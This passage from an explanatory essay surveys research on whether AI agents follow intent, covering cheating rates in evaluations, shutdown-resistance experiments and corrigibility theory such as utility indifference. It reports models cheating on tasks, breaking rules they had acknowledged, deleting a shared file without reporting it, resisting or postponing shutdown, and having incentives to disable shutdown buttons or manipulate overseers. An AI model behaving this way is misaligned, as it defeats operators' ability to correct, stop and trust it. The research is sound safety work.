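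To find out how much this matters, researchers repeated the experiments in seven settings and added prompts unrelated to the trait, such as "Venus spins clockwise." In one setting, they trained a model on playful French answers and tried to make it learn the French without the playfulness. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both. Irrelevant prompts also suppressed some traits partly or fully, although they gave the model no permission to do anything.

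If the model has tied its behaviour to one exact phrase, varying the phrase should break the tie. With thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, most of the French (the wanted trait) came back and the playfulness (the unwanted one) increased only slightly. In most settings, though, the unwanted trait came back as well. When the training data was insecure code, rewording entirely removed the protection against emergent misalignment. Just training with the model's default system prompt and testing with a different bland one also lowered the measured misalignment considerably.

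A second confound affects prompts that fully describe the training examples. If the prompt already makes the model produce the behaviour in the data, the model has very little left to learn from training, including anything bad. Several of the prompts that seemed to prevent emergent misalignment were of this kind.

The researchers could not determine how much of the benefit of inoculation comes from these effects. They used fairly weak models and one training run for each result, and in one setting irrelevant prompts made traits generalise better instead of worse. Their results are still a good reason to doubt any experiment that tests for a trait under only one new prompt. The trait may still be there, and it is likely to be strongest when a user writes something similar to the training prompt. Desirable traits may also depend on the prompt, so a model that follows intent reliably under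 the system prompt used in training may do so less reliably under a customer's.

### How often current models cheat

Cheating in these experiments could still be the product of artificial training. Evaluations of finished models provide a check. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted it as cheating if a model went outside the stated set of targets or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A second model searched the records for violations, and AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model probably missed some.

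*最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates for all five models: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the internet for existing solutions, attacked systems that were not targets, or looked for answers that the testing software might have leaked. In one case, a faulty set-up made the task impossible, but the model kept trying, wrote code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. Nobody was harmed, but people who give an agent an impossible task generally want to be told that it can't be done.

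These rates are more troubling because at least some of the models understood the rules they broke. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. At least in those cases, the models' understanding of the rules carried over without the disposition to act on it.

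Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and the results vary considerably between models. Each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. Because the deletion met the literal request, this scenario tests whether a model respects the purpose of its instructions as well as the wording.

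OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

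Cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%, so training capable agents clearly doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. Rates also differ widely within one company, with Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. AISI likewise attributes cheating largely to developers' training techniques and not only to a model's capability. But the two sets of figures can't be combined into a trend, because they cover different models and different kinds of task.

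A low rate also doesn't establish the model's motive. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly, but a reward-seeking model that expected penalties for cheating would also score well.

### Tasks that a shutdown would interrupt

Shutdown tests involve a similar conflict, with an unfinished task instead of the grade. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known ones, described in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). According to Thorstad, they asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

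The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. An explicit instruction to comply lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task still left the rate at 67%, while telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%.

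Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers rebuilt the environment and applied a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if it ran the command straight after the warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 7% of 1,000 episodes. When the first message mentioned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When the researchers then stated that the shutdown took priority over everything else and told the model to keep running the command, compliance reached 100%.

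Compliance stayed at 100% when Google DeepMind added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have provoked any drive for self-preservation. The same wording removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 episodes each. All three models also always complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. Google DeepMind concludes that the models were trying to complete what they took to be their main goal, and that this environment provides little evidence of a wish to survive. It doesn't claim that the clarified instructions would work elsewhere.

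Ambiguity is a convincing explanation for shutdown resistance when the model had not been told to accept a shutdown, but less so when it had. In a small replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* used a prompt instructing o4-mini to let itself be shut down even if it had not completed the task. That leaves little doubt about which instruction comes first, yet o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs. Suspicion about the shutdown message may explain some of this resistance. When Gemini disobeyed despite an advance instruction to comply, it raised the possibility in 89% of cases that the message was part of the puzzle.

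A commenter on the Google DeepMind post raised a different objection. Current models give explicit instructions so much weight, the commenter argued, that a clear one can override the idea that avoiding shutdown helps finish a task. That idea may still be present and could grow stronger with more training on long tasks. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about this one task is enough to explain the results, without any general drive to stay running. Both agree that the models put the task ahead of the shutdown until they were told not to. That is a failure for a model trained to follow intent, whether or not it has a drive to survive, because operators cannot anticipate every conflict and state the priority in advance.

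### Shutdown requests in ordinary work

The maths environment is a single contrived scenario. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a way to insert a shutdown request into any record of an agent at work. The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions each from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

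An agent may have good reason to ignore a request to stop, since the request could come from an attacker. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the agent check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for the check, and continuing to work also counted as non-compliance.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These rates are far lower than those in the maths environment, although the models and measure differed. Compliance in one setting was a poor predictor of compliance in another. For example, Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

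The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature system, so the request arrived as plain text. In another test, where stopping was the wrong response, they hid 32 shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a planted request |
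|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini's high compliance looks less impressive because it was also willing to stop for text in a data file. Claude Fable 5 often ignored plain requests and almost never followed planted ones, but it complied every time when a signature system let it check the source. This suggests that its apparent resistance was mostly doubt about who was asking. However, the signature system also came with instructions that identified the trusted operator and listed stopping as an available action, and these instructions may have increased compliance by themselves.

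Doubt about authority can't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had checked the signature and received confirmation. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent probably made a mistake, since it agreed to stop without asking for a delay but selected the option to postpone. A separate model classified these reasons from what the agents wrote, so they may not be the real causes. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in about half of the non-compliant responses.

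The wording of the request gives another clue about intent. In all three settings, agents complied most often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. Agents with a fixed objective of finishing the work should have treated a cancellation like any other order to stop. They behaved more like the flight-booking agent that drops the search when the traveller cancels. On SWE-bench, agents complied least often when warned that they had used 95% of their token budget, even though the warning included an order to stop immediately. Kimi K3 took it as a reason to hurry and apply the fix before the budget ran out.

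Models recognizing that they are being tested is a smaller problem here than in most evaluations. Two other models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, and SWE-chat transcripts with a shutdown request scored 0.788 on average, close to the 0.807 for transcripts of real use, though the tested models might judge them differently. All the tasks were software engineering, and the agents had no goals beyond the ones in their prompts, so the results don't show how a model would respond if training had given it a goal of its own. Biyani and colleagues also didn't test whether agents would try to prevent a request from being sent, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

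## Whether an intent-following agent is a utility maximiser

If a model is a utility maximiser and we know its utility function, we can work out what it will do in new environments. Coding agents usually stop when their operators cancel a task, which an agent with a fixed objective of finishing the work would not do, but they might still be utility maximisers of some other kind. Many warnings about advanced AI rest on the claim that any sufficiently capable agent will eventually act as a utility maximiser, however its developers trained it. If that claim is true, training agents to follow intent would at best delay the danger.

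### From preferences to a utility function

The claim starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A ticket for a flight with a 10% chance of cancellation is a lottery in this sense. One can describe the agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives them in roughly this form:

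- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both options carry the same added chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another such gamble is worse than Y.

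The utilities come from the agent's choices. Suppose the flight-booking agent prefers a direct flight to one with a stopover, and prefers the stopover to missing the conference. We can set the utility of the direct flight at 1 and of missing the conference at 0. To find the stopover's utility, we offer the agent either the stopover for certain or a gamble that gives it the direct flight with probability p and otherwise makes it miss the conference. If the agent is indifferent when p is 0.7, the stopover has a utility of 0.7, and the agent will turn down any such gamble with a smaller p. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding 5 to each would describe the same choices. The agent doesn't have to calculate utilities, because the theorem only concerns whether an observer could describe its choices this way.

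Some sensible agents break the axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which evaluates language models against all four, notes that continuity rules out lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration has absolute priority over another. Suppose an agent would pay any fare to avoid even a tiny chance of ignoring a traveller's cancellation. It would never prefer a gamble that includes this chance to paying a higher fare, so it violates continuity. Developers might well want an intent-following agent to give some rules this absolute priority.

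### The argument from wasted money

The usual reason to expect capable agents to satisfy the axioms is that violating them leaves an agent worse off. Philosophers illustrate this with a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers the morning flight to the noon flight, the noon flight to the evening flight, and the evening flight to the morning flight, and will pay £1 to exchange a ticket for one it prefers. Starting with the morning ticket, it pays for the evening one, then the noon one, then the morning one, and ends up with its original ticket and £3 less.

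Thornley reconstructs the general argument as follows. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. Supposedly, there are theorems showing that agents that can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies, so they will act as expected utility maximisers. People who make this argument often add that such agents will tend to acquire power and resist shutdown.

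Training discourages waste. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, running in circles lowered an agent's score. But training does so only for behaviour that affects the score, so it gives an agent little reason to be consistent about anything else.

If the argument were sound, a model trained to follow intent would settle on a fixed ranking of outcomes as it became more capable. It would then treat a new instruction as one more event that helps or hinders it in reaching the outcomes it ranks highly.

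### Every behaviour maximises something

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes an important objection in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. In 2018, Rohin Shah pointed out that an agent with preferences over whole histories of the world can behave in any way at all and still satisfy its preferences perfectly. We can construct a utility function of this kind for the intent-following agent:

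U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is what this agent would have done at that point, and 0 otherwise

Under this utility function, the agent's own behaviour always scores 1 and no behaviour can score higher, so the agent maximises expected utility. It scores 1 for buying the London ticket, for looking at fares to Paris once the conference has moved, and for stopping when the traveller cancels. The fixed-objective agent and a robot that only twitches also have utility functions of this form, each built from its own actions.

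Suppose a company puts the agent in charge of the system that delivers travellers' messages, so the agent could hold back a cancellation until it has bought the ticket. The function gives 1 to whatever the agent would do, so we have to know what it would do before we can use the function. Another function could agree with this one on every history in training and give 1 to holding the message back. We therefore can't predict what the agent will do in the new environment from the fact that it can be called a utility maximiser.

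The money pump argument has the same weakness. Byrnes describes a restaurant customer who keeps paying to swap one pizza for another. This looks self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza arrives in the end, but it makes sense if the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

An argument for danger therefore needs the further premise that the agent has a simple, stable utility function over outcomes. Such an agent values an action only for the state of the world it leads to. The function has to be simple enough that its values in familiar situations largely determine its values in new ones. It also has to stay the same when the operator asks for something else, since otherwise a cancellation would change the agent's goal instead of obstructing it. "Minimise the price of a ticket to London" meets these conditions, whereas the function constructed above scores actions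 directly and is as complicated as the agent itself.

Krakovna and Kramar's counting argument relies on a similar premise, because the functions they count assign rewards to states of the environment. If they instead counted functions that assign rewards to full histories of actions and observations, no majority would favour staying in operation.

Shah's critics mostly accept the construction. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's objection technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important link between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, taking goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts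 grants that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but suggests that agents will probably become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

That seems right for an agent that already cares about outcomes. If it wants both low fares and short journeys but trades them off inconsistently, a consistent exchange rate would get it more of at least one without losing any of the other. An agent that cares about responding well to the current request isn't inconsistent when it responds differently to a different request, so it has nothing to correct. Its concern for outcomes has to come from somewhere else, such as reinforcement learning that grades the results of long tasks. Shah thinks developers are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he objects to inferring this from the theorem.

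### Choosing without complete preferences

Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument, denying that the theorems it relies on exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments describe agents that accept bets guaranteeing a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem covers dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

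An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent that is indifferent between two £200 tickets will prefer whichever one becomes £1 cheaper. Suppose instead that an agent has no preference between a direct flight at £200 and a stopover flight at £120, because the traveller never said how much convenience was worth. If it still has no preference when the direct flight becomes £10 cheaper, it has a preferential gap. This violates completeness, even though the agent still has to do something.

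Such agents can also be money-pumped. Suppose an agent could have a direct flight at £200 (A). It passes up A for a stopover flight (B), which it doesn't consider worse, and then exchanges B for the same direct flight at £210 (A−). It ends up paying £10 more than it needed to for the direct flight.

However, nothing in the agent's preferences requires it to make the second exchange. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After passing up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps B. It has no preference for A− over B, so it loses nothing by its own standards. Thornley argues that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness.

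He also proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent had passed up option A, and the policy later ruled out B because it was worse than A, leaving only C, which was worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that everything ahead was worse than A, so it would not have passed A up.

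No utility function over the three tickets fits this agent. If it might choose either A or B, they must have equal utilities. It might also choose either A− or B when it hasn't been offered A, so those must have equal utilities too. That would make A and A− equal, but the agent prefers A. Shah's construction can still describe the agent, because a function over histories can depend on which tickets the agent has turned down. The two objections are compatible, since Thornley's concerns preferences over the tickets and Shah's concerns whole histories.

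A forum reply to the post *There are no coherence theorems* argues that the title is wrong and that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of making the argument. Other critics use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeat has some kind of consistency, so the disagreement is partly about words. A more serious worry is that each refusal restricts the agent's later choices, so over a long series of offers it might come to act much like an agent with complete preferences. Even so, Thornley's example shows that an agent can avoid dominated choices without having complete preferences.

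Preferential gaps could suit an intent-following agent, because instructions leave many details unspecified. But uncertainty about what the user wants doesn't by itself create a gap, since an uncertain agent might average over the possibilities and end up with complete preferences. Researchers have also proposed incomplete preferences as a way to make agents accept shutdown.

### Agents that evaluate their actions directly

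Christiano proposed a design called an approval-directed agent, which doesn't choose actions by ranking their outcomes. It estimates how highly its operator would rate each available act after thinking about it at length, then takes the act with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, chooses the act a that maximises

E[U(outcome) | a]

while an approval-directed agent maximises

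E[approval(a)]

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose the traveller has just cancelled, and the agent estimates an approval of 0.05 for buying the ticket, 0.60 for asking whether the traveller is sure and 0.95 for stopping. The agent stops. After a vaguer message, such as "I might not go after all", asking could have the highest estimate.

The approval-directed agent still maximises approval, but only of its current act. It has no reason to manipulate the traveller into being easier to please tomorrow unless the traveller would approve of the manipulation today. It can carry out long plans, though, since an operator may approve of a first step because of where it leads. Christiano uses the term "act-based agents" for the broader group of agents that choose acts by what the operator would want done now and have no long-term goal of their own. This group also includes agents that imitate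 what their operator would do.

The agent's behaviour depends on its estimate of approval. In a new environment, it has to predict ratings for acts unlike any that people have rated. If training taught it to predict the grader's judgement instead of the operator's, it will try just as hard to win the wrong party's approval.

In the discussion of Christiano's definition of intent alignment, Shah contrasted two ways to divide the problem. Designers can define the behaviour they want and then build a system that optimises for it, but the system will then optimise for any error in the definition too. Or they can build a system that is trying to do what they want and then make it competent enough to succeed. Such a system has a reason to look for mistakes about what they want, including its own. One reader considered this discussion the best concise argument for building something that doesn't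 look like an expected utility maximiser.

Others in the discussion were less convinced. If an agent doesn't yet know what its operator values, it should presumably avoid irreversible acts, but a critic pointed out that what counts as irreversible depends on those values. Cancelling a ticket is reversible if an identical one is still on sale and money doesn't matter, but not if the traveller needed the refund that week. Another critic saw no clear line between an agent that is badly wrong about what its user wants and one that is pursuing something else. This makes it hard to classify an agent from its behaviour, though the two should respond differently when the user corrects them.

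### Preferences about what happens along the way

Byrnes instead proposes an agent that keeps some goals about outcomes. An agent with preferences over future states judges a course of action by how the world will be once that course of action is over, or long afterwards. Humans have these preferences and also other kinds, which can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action.

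He thinks that preferences purely over future states fundamentally conflict with corrigibility. An AI that wanted whatever future states its overseer would prefer might resist being shut down, kill the overseer and dissect their brain to learn what those states are, and then bring them about. An AI that wanted humans to end up in control could disempower them now and restore their power much later. "The humans will remain in control" describes the whole period, so a ranking of final states can't express it.

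Byrnes therefore sketches an agent that scores each plan twice, once for how well it achieves some goal, such as making paperclips, and once for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. He suggests combining the scores with a weighted average or something more complicated. With equal weights, the agent could trade control for paperclips. It would choose a plan that scores 1.0 for paperclips and 0.6 for control, which averages 0.8, over one that scores 0.6 for paperclips and 0.9 for control, which averages 0.75. Requiring a control score above 0.6 would rule out the first plan.

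Byrnes also suggests scoring plans by whether the AI is acting as its programmers intended. Such an agent would follow intent while still pursuing goals in the world. It would need to learn the concept of acting as intended from books, videos and other data, and that concept might break down in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes imagines the agent noticing when this happens and either lowering the plan's score or asking a human. He calls this an important, hard and open question. He accepts that an agent that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control.

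A commenter raised a further problem. Suppose the AI would most like nobody to press its off-switch but, if someone does, would rather turn off than keep running. This AI would obey the switch, but it would also have a reason to stop people from pressing it. The commenter argued that corrigibility depends on what would happen if people chose differently, as well as on what does happen. Byrnes proposed giving a lower score to every history in which the AI manipulates people or disables the switch. That would help, but it relies on the AI applying the concept of manipulation correctly in new situations.

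Byrnes thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI to have goals about the distant future, and he criticises people who hope to avoid such goals altogether.

### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes, in both orders, and calculated how often it chose each one. To see whether a single ranking could explain the choices, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted the formula

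P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. An outcome with a large variance is one whose utility fluctuates a lot from one choice to the next.

Larger models fitted the formula better. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one with the three flights, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of the prizes, as expected utility requires. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

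Unlike the fit of Shah's function, the good fit here is not trivial, because these are rankings of outcomes. No developer would have intended some of these rankings. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The study also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models tended to dislike the futures that reversed their strongest preferences more than smaller models did. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a decline in corrigibility, but acknowledge that the result doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. A model might dislike such a future and still let its developers retrain it.

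The evidence for completeness is weaker. The researchers prompted models to answer only "A" or "B", so the models could not express a preferential gap, and then treated confident, consistent answers as evidence of completeness. But an agent with a gap might also answer confidently if it had an arbitrary habit of picking one option. Researchers could test for a gap by finding a choice on which a model is evenly split, improving one option slightly and checking whether the model's answers shift.

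A model's coherent ranking of outcomes may also not affect its behaviour outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without seeing this promise.

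Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. The models could do better, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. When the prize was funding for something harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work done with no sponsor mentioned.

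Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way do not act as incentives. That is a fair reading for these tasks, and it counts against the idea that the models work harder whenever something they rank highly is at stake. But we would also expect this result from a model that follows intent, because a faithful assistant should write an equally good essay whichever cause the sponsor supports. A preference could still matter when the task is to choose between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models available.

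*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models choose consistently by giving them 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied in severity and order of presentation. No model made transitive choices in every set, but most choices fit a single ranking of moral principles, and there was little sign of models switching between several rankings.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for several rankings rather than one. It uses a stricter test of whether a single ranking with random noise can explain a model's choices. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. When deciding whom a self-driving car should spare, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this rule by large margins more often than noise would explain. This is good evidence against a single ranking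 with equal noise on every option, but weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which can break the rule with only one ranking because it lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others.

It is also unclear whether coherence still increases with capability. The 2025 study found the upward trend. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted between 93.4% and 95.6% of each model's choices. The figure for Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, was 93.6%, slightly higher than for the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, and the scores may already be close to their maximum.

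### What to expect in a new environment

The descriptions predict different behaviour from the agent that controls the message system. Suppose it was trained only on bookings where it could not control messages, and a traveller now sends a cancellation.

| Description of the agent | What it does with the cancellation | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises a simple, stable function over tickets | Holds the message back until it has bought the ticket, if it expects to succeed | Wherever an instruction would cost it a ticket |
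| Maximises some function over histories | No prediction | No prediction |
| Has incomplete preferences | Depends on whether it prefers obeying to buying or has a gap between them | Where a gap leaves the choice to habit or chance |
| Chooses acts by expected approval | Delivers the message and stops, if it estimates approval correctly | Where people have rated nothing similar |
| Weighs its goal against human control | Delivers the message, unless the ticket outweighs the loss of control | Where its concept of control breaks down or its goal scores very highly |

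A single correct response to a cancellation can't show which kind of agent a model is, because even the ticket maximiser would deliver the message if it thought someone would notice the delay. Developers would learn more from the pattern of failures across environments. If a model has a stable goal over outcomes, its failures should all serve that goal and should be more frequent when it has more power to achieve it. An approval-directed model that misjudges unfamiliar acts should make mistakes that serve no common purpose, and clear feedback from the operator should correct them.

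The late o3 checkpoint that sided with the grader looks more like the first case. But if such a model sought reward only on some kinds of input, which Højmark and colleagues say is possible, no single simple utility function would predict its behaviour on an unfamiliar kind of input.

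## Whether a goal-directed agent can accept shutdown

Training a model to follow intent may still produce one that has a stable goal about outcomes. Shutdown usually stops such an agent from achieving its goal, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. Since at least 2010, researchers have looked for goals or preferences that would remove this reason and leave the agent good at its work. Developers could use such goals or preferences as a safeguard in case the disposition to follow intent fails to carry over to new environments.

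### What corrigibility requires

The usual technical definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
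4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. It therefore creates other agents only if they are corrigible too.

An agent that always stops when asked meets the first condition but could still fail the other three. Most shutdown tests of current language models cover only the first.

Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown than give an agent an ordinary goal and add penalties for deception, blocking the shutdown button and so on. They argue that if an agent would gain by misleading its programmers, it has a reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception misses. They compare the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

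They study a small version of the problem in which an expected utility maximiser acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers want a utility function that makes the agent shut down after a press, gives it no reason to cause or prevent a press, and makes it build only successors that obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

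### Utility indifference

Suppose the programmers give the agent a fixed number of points for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. The agent expects 10 points from its ordinary work, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. If the agent gets 2 points for shutting down, it expects 6 points from leaving the button alone. Disabling the button would use up 1 point's worth of work but secure the other 9, so the agent disables it. If the agent gets 20 points for shutting down, it expects 15 from leaving the button alone and 20 from making sure that someone presses it. An agent that couldn't reach the button might then do harm to provoke its programmers into pressing it.

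A reward of exactly 10 points removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If the agent won a lottery, for example, it would expect more than 10 points from carrying on and would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way around this. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or the person, and Armstrong's remedy was to make it indifferent so that it would have no reason to. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the payment for shutting down changes with the agent's prospects. Let N be the agent's score for its ordinary goal and S its score for shutting down properly. The agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f if somebody does, where

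f = E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed]

and E is the expected value given the agent's first action. If the agent expects 10 points from its work and 1 from shutting down, f is 9, so both cases are worth 10. If its prospects improve to 50 points, f rises to 49. The agent therefore won't give up even a hundredth of a point to change the chance of a press. After a press, f no longer depends on anything the agent does, so its best option is to shut down properly.

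Unfortunately, the same correction removes any reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery stop on command takes slightly longer, which reduces the expected score for ordinary work from 10 to 9.9. If the machinery keeps running after a shutdown, the shutdown score is −100 instead of 1. The agent's calculation for the case where someone presses the button is:

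- *Machinery that stops*: f = 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so the total is 1 + 8.9 = 9.9.
- *Machinery that keeps running*: f = 10 − (−100) = 110, so the total is −100 + 110 = 10.

The agent builds the machinery that keeps running, because f fully compensates it for the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that it makes this choice however small the saving and however large the loss after a shutdown. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend anything to repair a broken button. So an indifferent agent shuts down when someone presses a working button, but fails the third and fourth conditions.

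Indifference also gives the agent an incentive to shut itself down after bad luck. Suppose it earns 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could first build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and f raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. More generally, it would take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

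Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the counterfactual might fix the coin problem. They think the machinery problem is harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

### Corrigibility and coherent preferences

In *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) examined whether any agent with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences could be corrigible. In his toy environment, an agent moves between places A, B and C for ten steps and earns a reward that depends on where it finishes. Its designers will redirect it to a place of their choice unless it disables the correction.

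If the reward depends only on which place the agent reaches, the agent will accept correction towards any of the three places only if it values them all equally, which leaves it with no goal to pursue. The designers could instead give a higher reward for finishing after a correction than for finishing without one. The agent would then accept corrections, but it would also have a reason to manipulate the designers into correcting it when they weren't planning to.

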